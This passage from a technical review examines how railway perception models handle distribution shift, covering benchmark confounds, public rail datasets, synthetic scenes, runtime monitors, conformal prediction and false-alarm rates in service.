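The benchmark is also a weak test of detection at the distances that matter most to a fast train. Its "easy" level counts only objects that cover at least 50 × 50 pixels and are mostly visible, and its "moderate" level requires at least 30 × 30. A person nine pixels tall counts only at the "hard" level, which includes objects of every size. The trained DINO-DETR's score, averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.5 and above, is 39.6 on the easy level and 20.8 on the hard one. Its score on very small objects alone is probably lower still.

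### Missing categories and different labelling rules

About a third of the apparent improvement comes from categories missing from COCO rather than from how the images look. COCO has no category for catenary poles or signal poles, so a detector trained on it could only score zero on them. Averaged over all seven categories, DINO-DETR's AP@50 rises from 21.0 to 41.2, a gain of 20.2 points. Without the two kinds of pole, it rises from 29.4 to 43.1, a gain of 13.7 points.

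Bätz and colleagues counted COCO's "traffic light" class as a signal, but RAIL-BENCH labels only light signals that face the camera. A COCO-trained detector that correctly finds the back of a signal is therefore scored as wrong. Some of the rise from 14.9 to 35.1 probably comes from the model learning which signals to report.

Labelling rules may also explain much of the result for rail tracks. Bätz and colleagues trained three track-finding networks on RailSem19, an older public dataset, and then trained them further on RAIL-BENCH. To compute their new score, LineAP, they cut each predicted rail into short segments and check whether each segment lies close enough to a labelled one and points in nearly the same direction. The further training added about seven points for each network when the allowed distance was 3% of the track's width (roughly 5 cm), but only 1.5 to 3.1 points when it was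 20% (about 32 cm).

So the networks trained on RailSem19 mostly found the rails but placed them slightly off. RAIL-BENCH marks the outer edge of the rail head, which is about 7 cm wide. A network that had learned to mark the middle would be 3.5 cm off everywhere, leaving only 1.5 cm of its 5 cm tolerance. This explanation is an inference from the scores, and better localisation in general could produce the same pattern. Labels also change over time. In November 2026, KIT, the Karlsruhe institute that hosts the benchmark, released a second version of the track data with refined annotations.

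The vegetation test has the largest confound. A network assigns every pixel to low vegetation, high vegetation or background, and the score is the mean IoU (mIoU) of the three classes. Between the rails, DeepLabV3+ scores 44.1 after training on RailSem19 and 67.6 after training on RAIL-BENCH. But RailSem19's annotators labelled plants on the track as track, so p(y|x) differs between the two datasets. A network that learned this rule correctly will predict no plants there, and the version trained on RailSem19 indeed has an IoU of only 0.1 for low vegetation between the rails. Over whole images, where the labelling rules mostly agree, the RailSem19 version scores 71.5 and the RAIL-BENCH version scores 77.3.

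The figure of 44.1 also makes the first network look better than it is. The reported scores imply a background IoU of about 99 for both networks, because plants cover very little of the track bed. A network that found no plants would therefore score about 33. When vegetation is measured as a single category, the score rises from 16.7 to 60.3. This improvement is a strong case for labelling plants on the track, though it rests on 65 test images. It is weak evidence about what happens when a railway's scenery changes.

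### What the public datasets contain

A model can only learn conditions that someone has recorded and labelled. Four public datasets are especially relevant to driverless trains.

| Dataset | Size | Where and when | Staged danger | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 | 8,500 images from 530 videos | Dozens of countries, varied weather and light | No | Few labelled people and vehicles |
| OSDaR23 | 45 sequences, about 2.5 minutes | Hamburg, September 2021 | Yes | No rural lines, one month |
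| OSDaR26 | 77 sequences, about 29 minutes | Stations, towns, main lines and rural lines | Yes | Many nearly identical frames |
| RailGoerl24 | 61 sequences, 12,205 images | One German test site, one day in April 2024 | Yes | No night images, one location |

RailSem19 has by far the widest geographical range, covering 38 countries according to *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026). But it has few of the labels that obstacle detection needs. Valach and Gruber (2025), in *RailSafeNet*, a warning system for trams, found only 234 boxes around people, 172 around cars and 11 around trucks. When they checked the pixel-level labels by hand, they also found many misleading labels and missed objects. Their detector's AP@50 for people rose from 72.3 to 81.4 after training on RailSem19, but they tested on a tenth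 of the images and matched each part of the split to the make-up of the whole dataset. This split leaves roughly 23 people to test on and removes most of the shift between training and test images.

*OSDaR23* (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023) contains data from colour and infrared cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), with labels for 20 categories of object. But the train moves only about 426 m across all its sequences. OSDaR26 has a similar design and is about ten times as large.

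Because drivers warn people on the track, ordinary recordings should contain few unwarned people at close range. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap with footage of actors of different ages, with and without safety jackets, including one lying across the rails and one in a kangaroo costume. For safety, the train always moved away from them. Individual images are still usable, but a model trained to follow people over time would learn that they shrink as the train moves. The camera spreads 1,920 pixels over 85.7 degrees, so an adult is about 23 pixels tall at 100 m and six at 400 m. The dataset is therefore better suited to slow trains and nearby people than to main-line speeds.

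Larger collections exist but are less open. Diotallevi and colleagues describe 88 minutes of recordings with more than seven million labels, available on request from DB InfraGO, the German infrastructure company. The recordings come from only two cities, Hamburg and Berlin.

### Rail-trained detectors on newer rail images

The closest thing to a test on a new railway comes from R2DATO, a European project on automated trains. Its Data Factory is a shared system for collecting, labelling and simulating rail data and for training models on that data. In *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training*, Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues (2025) took Faster R-CNN, an older detector trained on COCO, and trained one copy further on OSDaR23 and another on RailGoerl24. On held-out scenes from the same datasets, the average score at an IoU threshold of 0.75 nearly tripled for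 both.

A test added in 2026 used newer images from Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company. The results below use the same 0–100 scale as the earlier ones.

| Training | Persons, AP@50 | Persons, AP over stricter thresholds too | Trains, AP@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO only | 61.7 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| COCO, then OSDaR23 | 43.7 | 28.1 | 7.7 |
| COCO, then RailGoerl24 | 59.6 | 35.6 | Not tested |

Training on OSDaR23 made the detector much worse at finding people in the newer images, lowering AP@50 by 18 points. That loss is larger than DINO-DETR's gain for persons in RAIL-BENCH, and it comes mainly from missed people, the more dangerous kind of error. Neumaier and colleagues call it a slight trade-off and suggest lowering the confidence threshold and accepting more false alarms. This could recover some of the missed people, but it would probably not close the gap, because AP already covers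 many thresholds. Training on RailGoerl24 made little difference.

The two sets of images differ in several ways. OSDaR23 dates from September 2021, and the newer recordings from three days in November and December 2022. In the newer images, the trains are mostly far away and in the dark, and they look quite different from those in OSDaR23. The training data may also have played a part, because Neumaier and colleagues left out OSDaR23's labels for objects that were more than half hidden. A detector trained this way can learn to treat mostly hidden people as background, which would lower its score on any test that counts them.

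The test is also very small. *Release of the Open Data Set* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2026) lists 480 images in four sequences, with 93 different people and 13 trains. Judging by the file names, two of the sequences come from the same run, about half a minute apart, and they contain the same numbers of tracks, poles and signals, so there are only about three independent scenes. The result shows that gains within one dataset need not carry over to another, even at the same railway company, but the test is too small to estimate how large the loss usually is.

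A likely reason rail training helped in RAIL-BENCH but hurt here is that RAIL-BENCH's training images are more varied. They come from many places and cameras, while OSDaR23 shows a few minutes in one city. RAIL-BENCH's test images also come from the same sources as its training images and follow the same labelling rules, which makes its test easier in that respect.

The COCO-trained detector did poorly on bicycles in RailGoerl24. Neumaier and colleagues suspect that it had partly learned to expect bicycles on roads or beside people. If so, even a familiar object becomes harder to recognise on a railway track. Further training greatly improved the score, but RailGoerl24 has only two sequences with a bicycle, one standing and one lying down. Every model scored zero for bicycles in the newer images, but these contained too few bicycles for the result to mean much.

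Shift can appear even within a single dataset. In *A Data-Centric Approach to 3D Semantic Segmentation of Railway Scenes*, Münger, Ronecker and colleagues (2025) trained a network to label the lidar points in OSDaR23. Its IoU for buffer stops, which mark the end of a track, was 93.9 on the validation scenes but 0.5 on the test scenes. They explain that the validation scenes closely resembled the training scenes, while the test scenes contained much sparser points. For trains, the IoU fell from 86.4 to 59.9. It rose for some other categories, including persons, so the test scenes were not uniformly harder.

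Lidar perception also worsens with distance. On the validation scenes, Münger and colleagues measured an IoU for persons of 81.2 at 40–60 m and 31.4 at 60–80 m. When they copied people from other scenes into the training data at longer distances, the 60–80 m score rose to 49.9. Part of the loss therefore came from a shortage of distant training examples, which developers can correct.

### The signal check at 400 metres

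*Milestone Determination*, by Hunter's group, reports a small test of shift using signals from a country outside the training data. The researchers trained a YOLOv11 detector on OSDaR23, then photographed green signals on British main lines from 400 m away with 2K cameras (images about 2,000 pixels wide). The detector found none of the signals.

They chose the distance from a British rule that a driver must be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it. At 125 mph, or about 55 m/s, this gives

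55 × 4 = 220 m and 55 × 8 = 440 m.

The window allows time to read the signal but not to stop at it. A train at this speed needs well over a kilometre to stop, so the warning has to come from earlier signals.

The researchers blame the small size of the signals and the low resolution of OSDaR23, which they put at between 240 and 1,200 lines. But Bätz and colleagues list its colour images at about 4 to 10 megapixels, more than a 2K camera provides. The resolution of the British images is a more convincing explanation. If the camera has a 60-degree view, or about 34 pixels per degree, a 1 m signal head is about five pixels tall at 400 m, and a 20 cm lamp is about one. By default, YOLO models shrink images to 640 pixels on the longer side. If the researchers kept that setting, the signal head was less than two pixels tall at that distance.

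If resolution is the cause, a lens with a narrower field of view would help, but more training data from Britain would not help much. But British signals also look different from German ones, so the check does not show whether resolution or the change of country caused the failure. Testing the detector on British signals at 100 m and German signals at 400 m would help separate the two. If it detected the British signals but missed the German ones, distance would be the main problem. The check shows that this combination of detector and camera failed, but not that detectors trained in Germany generally fail in Britain.

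### Synthetic scenes

Researchers can also create the missing conditions artificially. In *Towards Scenario-based Safety Validation for Autonomous Trains with Deep Generative Models*, Decker, Bhattarai and Lebacher (2023) trained the network PSPNet on 7,140 images from RailSem19 to assign a category to every pixel. They then used a generative network to change the weather and lighting in the remaining 1,360 images.

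The generative network takes a map of which object is where and a set of numbers that describes the visual style of each region. Decker and colleagues sorted these styles into ten groups and picked out those that looked cloudy, sunny, night-time or snowy. They then replaced the style of the sky to change the light, or the styles of all regions to add snow, and had the network redraw the scene. The map stays the same, so the original labels still apply. In principle this is pure covariate shift, which is very hard to get from real recordings.

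| Category (IoU) | Original | Cloudy | Sunny | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 62 | 50 | 48 | 32 | 47 |
| Vehicle on rails | 73 | 63 | 58 | 17 | 56 |
| Car | 75 | 68 | 66 | 47 | 63 |
| Rail track | 89 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 86 |

Detection scores for the night versions are about 56 points lower than for the originals for vehicles on rails and 30 points lower for people, while the tracks remain easy to find. The sunny and cloudy versions also score well below the originals, although ordinary daylight should not be difficult for a network trained on RailSem19, so much of that loss probably comes from the redrawing itself. Compared with the average of the sunny and cloudy scores, night scores are about 43 points lower for vehicles on rails and 17 points lower for people.

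Even the corrected figures are uncertain, because the redrawing may work worse at night than by day. Decker and colleagues found clear flaws in images with buildings, people and cars, and in one example a vehicle on the track looked unnatural by the time the network missed it. They therefore want a person to inspect such cases, which is sensible but limits how many images can be tested. The method is most useful for finding conditions worth recording for real, such as night.

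Other researchers build scenes with game engines or simulators. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on synthetic images often perform significantly worse on real ones. It lists differences in object appearance, environment, sensors, background complexity and scene composition. *SynRailObs* (2025), which presents a synthetic railway-obstacle dataset, acknowledges a significant gap between game-engine images and reality, but reports that models trained on its own synthetic images did about as well as models trained on real ones.

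These results are compatible if the synthetic images are good enough or the real training data poor enough. Few real obstacle images exist, so the second condition is easy to meet. Matching a model trained on real images is then a modest achievement, but still useful for objects that nobody can safely put in front of a train.

R2DATO's simulation leaves much work to be done. The team modelled part of the Hamburg S-Bahn and placed four stationary obstacles on the track: a van, a trolley, a rock and some pallets. Each run lasts 30 seconds. According to *Release of the Open Data Set*, the team reduced the quality of the simulated sensor output to keep the simulation stable, which widens the gap with real sensors. The simulation does include a rock, which most real datasets lack, but one example represents little of the variety among rocks.

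Developers could make synthetic tests more credible by simulating a stretch of line that they have also filmed in ordinary daylight and comparing a detector's scores on the real and simulated footage. If the scores differ widely, the detector's results in simulated fog are weak evidence of how it would perform in real fog. Similar scores would make the fog results more believable, although the simulated fog could still be unrealistic.

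### Tests across countries, seasons, weather and sensors

Tests that change only one of these conditions are scarce. R2DATO had labelled images from both Germany and France, so a direct comparison between the countries was possible, but Neumaier and colleagues left out the French images because the French railway had used a different labelling scheme. In the same report, they note a clear lack of data for heavy rain, dense fog and low sun.

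*TWIST* (Ali, Stenger and colleagues, 2026) presents a new dataset designed to cover different weather and seasons, with real images of trains in rain, snow and fog and at night. The dataset is meant for railway monitoring and its only target is trains, so it can help to test the detection of other trains in fog, but not of people.

Two existing collections would allow cleaner tests than any published so far. Diotallevi and colleagues recorded data from a track maintenance vehicle and a commuter train, which carried different sets of cameras, lidars and radars. Both ran in Hamburg, and the same team labelled the data from both. Training a detector on one vehicle's Hamburg images and testing it on the other's would give an estimate of how much a change of sensors reduces the detector's performance.

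Bätz and colleagues mention the Nordland recordings, which show the same 728 km train journey in Norway once in each season. Researchers use them to estimate a train's movement from its camera images. Labelling the signals, poles and vegetation at matching points along the line would make it possible to measure how much worse a detector trained on the summer journey performs in winter. It would not help much to test how well a detector finds people or obstacles, which ordinary recordings rarely contain.

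## Experiments with monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs

Tests on images can only cover conditions that someone has recorded or simulated. A runtime monitor checks a learned model's inputs or outputs while the system is in service and raises an alarm when the model may be wrong. Most monitors that researchers have tried on railway images look for inputs unlike the training data. The experiments give a fair idea of how well these monitors detect strange objects in familiar scenes, but very little evidence about how they handle new weather, routes or cameras.

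### How a monitor turns an image into an alarm

A monitor calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The score usually comes from the model's confidence, the distance to training examples or a reconstruction error.

Confidence is the cheapest of these, because the model already supplies it. A classifier calculates a number l_k, called a logit, for each category k, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

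P(k) = exp(l_k) / Σ exp(l_j), summed over all categories j.

The monitor raises an alarm if the highest softmax probability is low. Ferreira and colleagues warn that softmax only rescales the logits and often gives overconfident predictions. If a network with only the classes "person" and "train" receives a picture of a boulder, logits of 4 and 1 give "person" a probability of 95%. Logits of −4 and −7 also give 95%, although both are very low, because the probability depends only on the difference between them.

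A distance-based monitor compares a new image's features, which are the numbers the network calculates on the way to its answer, with those of the training images. It raises an alarm if even the nearest training images' features are far away. Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a network that has only learned to tell its categories apart may lack the features that would reveal something new.

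Reconstruction error is the difference between an image and the copy of it made by an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on familiar images tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the error can serve as a score for how unfamiliar an image is. But Ferreira and colleagues note that the autoencoder may not learn the same features as the detector it monitors, so it may accurately rebuild an image that the detector gets wrong.

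Some monitors check simple image statistics, such as brightness and noise, without using neural networks. Ferreira and colleagues consider these monitors good at detecting sensor defects and changes in weather or light, but poor at detecting new kinds of object.

Developers set the threshold using familiar images held out of training. For a 5% false-alarm rate, they choose the score that 5% of those images exceed. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, so it does not give the false-alarm rate at any particular one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Results vary a lot between tests. Ferreira and colleagues cite an earlier study of their own in which several published monitors did poorly, despite good results in the original papers.

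### ProtoDistVAE on a commuter train

Orglmeister and colleagues, who work mainly at DB InfraGO, combined distance and reconstruction error in a monitor called ProtoDistVAE. It takes a crop, a small picture cut out of a camera image, and processes it in five steps:

1. An encoder network compresses the crop into a list of numbers z, which marks a point in a space with many dimensions.
2. The system measures the distance d_k from z to the prototype of each category k. A prototype is a point that training places at the centre of a category's examples. The rail version has one for people and one for trains.
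3. It converts each distance into a logit, l_k = −(d_k/α)^β, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The nearest prototype gets the highest.
4. A decoder network rebuilds the crop from z. LPIPS, an image comparison method calibrated to human judgements of similarity, measures how far the copy differs from the original.
5. The system puts the distance score and the reconstruction error on a common scale and fuses them into one score.

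With α and β both set to 2, the logit is −d²/4, which hardly changes close to the prototype. Crops of different people can therefore keep the different positions that the decoder needs to rebuild them. Orglmeister and colleagues started from ProtoVAE, in which the pull was strong near the prototype. Different crops could collapse onto nearly the same point, which made the copies worse.

The system needs both scores because a crop can be far from both prototypes and still get a high probability for one of them. A crop halfway between the two prototypes gets a probability of 50% for each, which is a clear warning. But a crop at distance 9 from "person" and 10 from "train" has logits of −20.25 and −25, so "person" gets 99%. Only the reconstruction error could reveal that this crop is unfamiliar.

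To combine the two scores, the system first rescales each so that a low percentile of its values on familiar validation crops becomes 0 and a high percentile becomes 1. It then takes either the larger score (the L∞ norm) or the square root of the sum of the scores' squares (the L2 norm). The L2 norm can raise an alarm when both scores are moderately high but neither reaches the threshold. For example, if both scores are 0.8 and the threshold is 1, the L2 norm is 1.13, while the L∞ norm is 0.8. The reported rail results use the L∞ norm.

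For the rail test, Orglmeister and colleagues used video from a camera on one commuter train in normal operation. An automatic detector proposed people and trains, and humans checked the results. This produced 8,351 crops of people, 8,340 of trains and 5,001 of non-objects, where the detector had reported something that was not there. They used 60% of the people and train crops for training, 10% for validation and 30%, about 5,000 crops, for testing. They used all the non-objects for testing.

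The method reached its best AUROC, 88.8%, by fusing the reconstruction error with the highest softmax probability. It reached 87.9% when a ratio of distances replaced that probability. PixMix, an existing method that mixes fractal patterns into the training images, was also among the best.

An AUROC of 88.8% is still low for an alarm that has to run for hours without false alarms. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar crops followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 53% of the non-objects, and one with a 0.1% rate would catch only about 9%. These figures are rough because the real distributions probably have other shapes.

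The bigger problem is that the monitor was tested only under familiar conditions. The non-objects were false detections in the same footage as the people and trains, and Orglmeister and colleagues acknowledge that this footage varies little in perspective, weather, lighting and colour. The monitor learned to recognise many false detections, but nobody tested whether it would detect fog, a new camera or another route.

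Results on general image collections suggest that ProtoDistVAE would have difficulty with varied images. Its AUROC was 99.9% on handwritten digits, but only 65.3% when separating photographs in 100 everyday categories from similar-looking ones outside them, compared with 79.9% for a simple nearest-neighbour monitor. A railway's images over a full year are more varied than one train's footage, so the rail result may well be close to a best case.

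The method also checks only the crops that the detector proposes, so it cannot raise an alarm for a person the detector misses completely. Its alarms are ambiguous, because a crop that resembles neither a person nor a train could be a shadow, which the train can ignore, or a boulder, for which it must brake.

### Predicting missed people

A monitor can instead learn to predict when the detector will miss someone. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran the detector YOLOv8 on COCO photographs and labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. Their monitor compares YOLOv8's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images. It learns to map both sets of features into one 64-dimensional space, where they point in similar directions for safe images and different directions for unsafe ones.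 A large angle between them triggers the alarm. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so an input unfamiliar to both networks should also trigger it.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% without a monitor. With a monitor based on the distance to the fifth-nearest training example, it found only 65.1%. Most of the misses occurred in ordinary photographs, where a check for novelty hardly helps. This supports Ferreira and colleagues' point that familiar data is not always safe.

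The advantage shrank under distribution shift, when Zimmermann and colleagues applied the same threshold to cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and photographs in bad weather. Their monitor averaged 34.2%, and the nearest-neighbour monitor averaged 32.8%. On the bad-weather photographs, the closest to railway conditions, they scored 71.4% and 68.3%. None of the images came from trains. The measure also ignores how many images a monitor rejects, so a monitor that rejected nearly everything could score well even though it would keep a train from moving.

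### Learning what an empty track looks like

Because railway track looks much the same everywhere, a monitor can learn what it looks like and flag whatever departs from it, without needing a list of obstacles. In *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*, Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to label each pixel as railway or background. They used 26,810 obstacle-free crops of track from RailSem19, and about 1.3 million pictures of other things as examples of background.

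The network labels each pixel using only the surrounding patch of 21 × 21 pixels. The patch is deliberately small so that the network has to rely on local texture. DeepLabV3, a standard network that uses much more of the image, learns that the space between two rails is always railway, because its training images show no obstacles there. It therefore tends to label small obstacles as railway too.

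To find obstacles, the method needs the track's location in the image. Brucker and colleagues assume that this location comes from a map, the train's position and the camera's geometry. The method treats a pixel as anomalous if it should be track but looks like background, and it treats a dense group of anomalous pixels as an obstacle.

They also tried a version that adds information about the whole scene. An autoencoder first produces an obstacle-free copy of the image, and a second network with a small field of view then marks where the copy and the original differ in meaning.

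The test used 7,142 images, made by pasting objects from another photo collection into RailSem19 images. The AUROC over the track pixels was 92.6% for the local method, 93.6% for the best version with scene information and 81.7% for DeepLabV3. F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.863 for the local method and 0.535 for DeepLabV3. An obstacle counted as found if the centre of the flagged area lay inside its box. The local method's F1 stayed above 0.83 for patches from 13 to 51 pixels wide.

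These are good results for a small network trained without any images of obstacles on tracks. But pasted objects are probably easier to detect than real ones, even though the researchers smoothed the edges and adjusted the brightness. The objects also came from everyday photographs, as did the background examples used in training. Because the network relies on local texture, a boulder of the same stone as the ballast would be a harder test.

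The method can also fail under distribution shift. In one image, the local network flagged sand between the rails as an obstacle because its training data included no such sand. Some versions with scene information handled sand or grass correctly, but they failed when a large obstacle hid too much of the track for the autoencoder to reconstruct it. Brucker and colleagues suggest that the local method may suit safety-critical use better because it is simpler and has fewer ways to fail.

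At long distances, a small error in the camera's direction would also make the method check the ground beside the track. An error of 0.1 degrees moves the expected track sideways by about 1.7 m at 1 km, which is more than the distance between the rails.

In *A Universal Railway Obstacle Detection System Based on Optical-Flow Guided Semi-Supervised Segmentation*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2025) also tried to separate the track area from anything lying on it, but they trained on artificial obstacles. They automatically cut people and animals out of photographs and pasted them onto fewer than 100 pictures of empty track. They also pasted in random textured shapes to stand in for unknown objects, producing 10,000 training images altogether. A second copy of each image shows the object shifted by 5 to 10 pixels. A separate network uses the two copies to estimate optical flow, the movement of each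 point between images, and the main network takes this as an additional input.

The test images show real obstacles at a site about 70 m long in Chengdu, where machines can produce rain and fog. Rocks, parcels, cubes and branches did not appear in the training data. The table gives the IoU between the predicted and actual obstacle areas, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Distance | All obstacles | Pedestrians | Rocks | Branches |
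|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 93.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 87.1 |
| 10–30 m | 89.8 | 94.2 | 93.1 | 78.4 |
| 30–50 m | 84.9 | 90.7 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| 50–70 m | 72.6 | 78.4 | 73.2 | 58.3 |

The rock results are encouraging because they show an unfamiliar kind of object on a real track. But the camera was stationary and at the same site that supplied the training backgrounds, so the track was already familiar. Guo and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate or separate scores for rain and fog. A train braking at 0.9 m/s² could stop within 70 m only if it were travelling at about 40 km/h or less.

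Adding optical flow raised the mean IoU of DeepLabV3 only from 82.5 to 84.3 at close range and from 74.7 to 74.9 at long range. It would probably help even less with distant objects seen from a moving train. At 160 km/h, a train travels 4.4 m between images taken a tenth of a second apart, so an object 1 km ahead would grow by only 0.4%, or 0.04 pixels for a person nine pixels tall.

### Conformal prediction for signals

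Conformal prediction adds a margin to a model's output and guarantees how often the enlarged output will contain the right answer. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applied it to boxes around French light signals, because a later step that reads the colour of the lamps needs the whole signal inside the box.

The researchers used 1,395 images from videos of 25 railway lines and set 700 aside for calibration. For each signal the detector found in the calibration images, they measured how far the true box extended beyond the predicted one on each side. They sorted the errors for each side and took a value near the top as the margin to add to that side of every future box.

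Suppose the target is to contain the whole signal 90% of the time. Splitting the permitted 10% of failures equally among the four sides allows 2.5% for each. With 399 calibration errors, the margin for a side is the 390th smallest, since 0.975 × 400 = 390. If a new error comes from the same conditions as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 400 possible ranks, so it exceeds the margin at most 2.5% of the time, however accurate the detector is.

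Before the correction, 10.6% of the detected signals lay completely inside their boxes. The correction raised this share to 92.1% with margins in pixels and to 89.4% with margins proportional to the size of the box. The guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions, so 89.4% in one test does not contradict it. The proportional margins increased the area of the boxes by a factor of about 2.3.

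The guarantee depends on the calibration data and the service data being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A shift breaks this assumption. Suppose 2.5% of calibration errors exceed a margin of 8 pixels and 15% exceed 4 pixels. If fog doubles every error, 15% will exceed the 8-pixel margin, and the calculation will not detect the change. Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees will need adapting to the continuous data streams that a deployed system receives.

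It also covers only signals that the detector finds, because a missed signal has no box to enlarge. If a detector finds 80% of signals and the boxes contain 90% of those, only 72% of all signals end up inside a box.

In a follow-up with 3,414 images from 41 lines, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the same group extended the method to other kinds of error, such as the share of a signal's pixels outside the box. Let R(λ) be the average error on n calibration images with a margin of size λ, where each error lies between 0 and 1. The method picks the smallest margin for which

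n/(n+1) × R(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α,

where α is the permitted average error. With 699 images and a limit of 10%, the calibration average can be at most 9.87%. This is often closer to what a railway needs, because a box that cuts off one row of pixels may still be good enough. The assumption about exchangeable data remains.

Developers can set a monitor's alarm threshold in the same way. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%, they need at least 999 calibration images, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score among them. Collecting 999 images at one every five seconds takes less than an hour and a half of driving, but if they all come from one sunny afternoon, the guarantee doesn't cover driving in November.

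### An instruction to ignore the detector

Large models that process both images and text are trained on far more kinds of object than a railway detector, so they might detect what it misses. *RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. A small detector lists the objects in each video frame and their movements. A large model then receives this list with a few selected frames and answers questions about the hazard and the right response.

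They also built a benchmark from RailSem19 and RailGoerl24, with 20,000 questions about still images and 1,168 about video clips. On the video questions, the combined system raised the overall score of the Qwen3-VL model from 71.01 to 76.64 and of InternVL3.5 from 60.60 to 67.92. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where scoring depends less on a judge's opinion, rose from 84.36% to 84.93% for Qwen3-VL and from 67.16% to 75.43% for InternVL3.5.

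Qwen models generated the questions and reference answers, and another Qwen model scored the written answers. People reviewed all the video questions, but a bias toward certain phrasing shared by the Qwen models could still affect the scores. The benchmark measures how well a model describes and reasons about a scene, not how often the system detects an unfamiliar obstacle.

One result relevant to monitoring is that InternVL3.5's overall score fell to 52.50 with a detector that had no rail training, below its score without any detector. A poor list of objects from the detector can evidently mislead the model.

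Zhang and colleagues therefore added a safeguard. If the detector reports no objects in several consecutive images, the system instructs the large model to ignore the detector and rely on the images alone. They demonstrated this with a bicycle lying across a rail. The detector found nothing in 20 images, so the system added the instruction, and the large model identified the bicycle and the danger of a collision.

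This is a single case, and the instruction contained part of the answer, since it names bicycles, rocks and debris as things the detector often misses. Zhang and colleagues did not run the benchmark without the safeguard, so the safeguard's effect on the scores is unknown. The trigger is also a poor sign of an unfamiliar object. Most track is empty, so the instruction would appear almost constantly on a quiet line. At a busy station, the detector would usually find someone on the platform, so the instruction would not appear even if a bicycle were on the rails.

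The system is also slow, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. With Qwen3-VL, it produces about 10 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. A 100-token answer would take almost 10 seconds, during which a train at 160 km/h covers about 430 m. Shorter answers or faster hardware would reduce the delay, so this problem seems easier to solve than the lack of evidence about detection.

### False alarms over an hour of driving

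A false-alarm rate that seems low in a test can be too high for service. Suppose a monitor checks ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them. If the checks are independent, there will be an average of 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. At the 5% rate that Zimmermann and colleagues used, there would be 1,800 an hour. A railway that accepts one false alarm per 1,000 hours would need a rate of about 0.000003% per check.

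If a dangerous input occurs once every 100 hours, the monitor will raise about 3,600 false alarms for each real one. Zimmermann and colleagues call the likely result alarm fatigue. On a driverless train, the alarms would either cause needless braking or go to remote staff, who would soon learn to dismiss them.

The checks aren't independent, however, because images a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. Suppose that after a false alarm, the next image has a 90% chance of causing another. There are still an average of 36 images an hour that cause false alarms, but they come in runs of about ten, so there are only about 3.6 separate events an hour.

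An obvious remedy is to require three alarms in a row. How well this works depends almost entirely on independence:

| Rule | False events if images are independent | False events if 90% of alarms repeat |
|---|---|---|
| One alarmed image | 36 an hour | 3.6 an hour |
| Three in a row | One in about 28,000 hours | 2.9 an hour |

Combining images removes brief random errors, such as sensor noise in a single image. It does little against a low sun or a dirty lens, which affects every image for minutes. Some causes last too long to wait out. For example, if a stretch of line has sand between the rails, Brucker and colleagues' local method could flag the sand every time a train passes.

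Waiting for three alarms in a row also uses up braking distance. It takes at least 0.2 seconds longer than waiting for one, and a train at 160 km/h travels 9 m in that time. If a real obstacle triggers the monitor in only 70% of images, independently in each, three alarms in a row take 6.4 images on average, compared with 1.4 for a single alarm. The train travels about 22 m in the additional half-second.

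These delays are acceptable, but checks have to be further apart to be closer to independent. Andéol and colleagues left at least three seconds between images in their signal dataset so that the images would not be too dependent on each other. Three checks at that spacing take six seconds, in which the train travels 267 m, or about a quarter of its braking distance. Combining readings from different sensors at the same moment may work better, provided that fog or glare does not affect them all.

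False alarms can also be dangerous if the system responds by discarding a detection. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, tested a monitor for signal detection in a simulated shunting yard. The monitor uses conventional image processing, such as searching for contours, to confirm that a detected signal has the expected shape, and rejects the detection if it can't. In all the simulations compared here, the train also had data on where the signals stood and stopped if it didn't detect one where it was expected.

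Across 500 runs, the monitor reduced false detections from 20,611 to zero, but correct detections fell from 9,155 to 2,094, and the share of safe runs fell from 82.8% to 63.0%. In some runs, a signal changed back to stop after the train had correctly detected permission to proceed. The monitor rejected the correct detection of the stop signal, so the train ran past it. When Gruteser and colleagues exempted stop signals from the check, 80.4% of runs were safe. A rejected detection should evidently make the train more cautious, although what it should do depends on the rest of its design.

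### Giving up control beyond a measured shift

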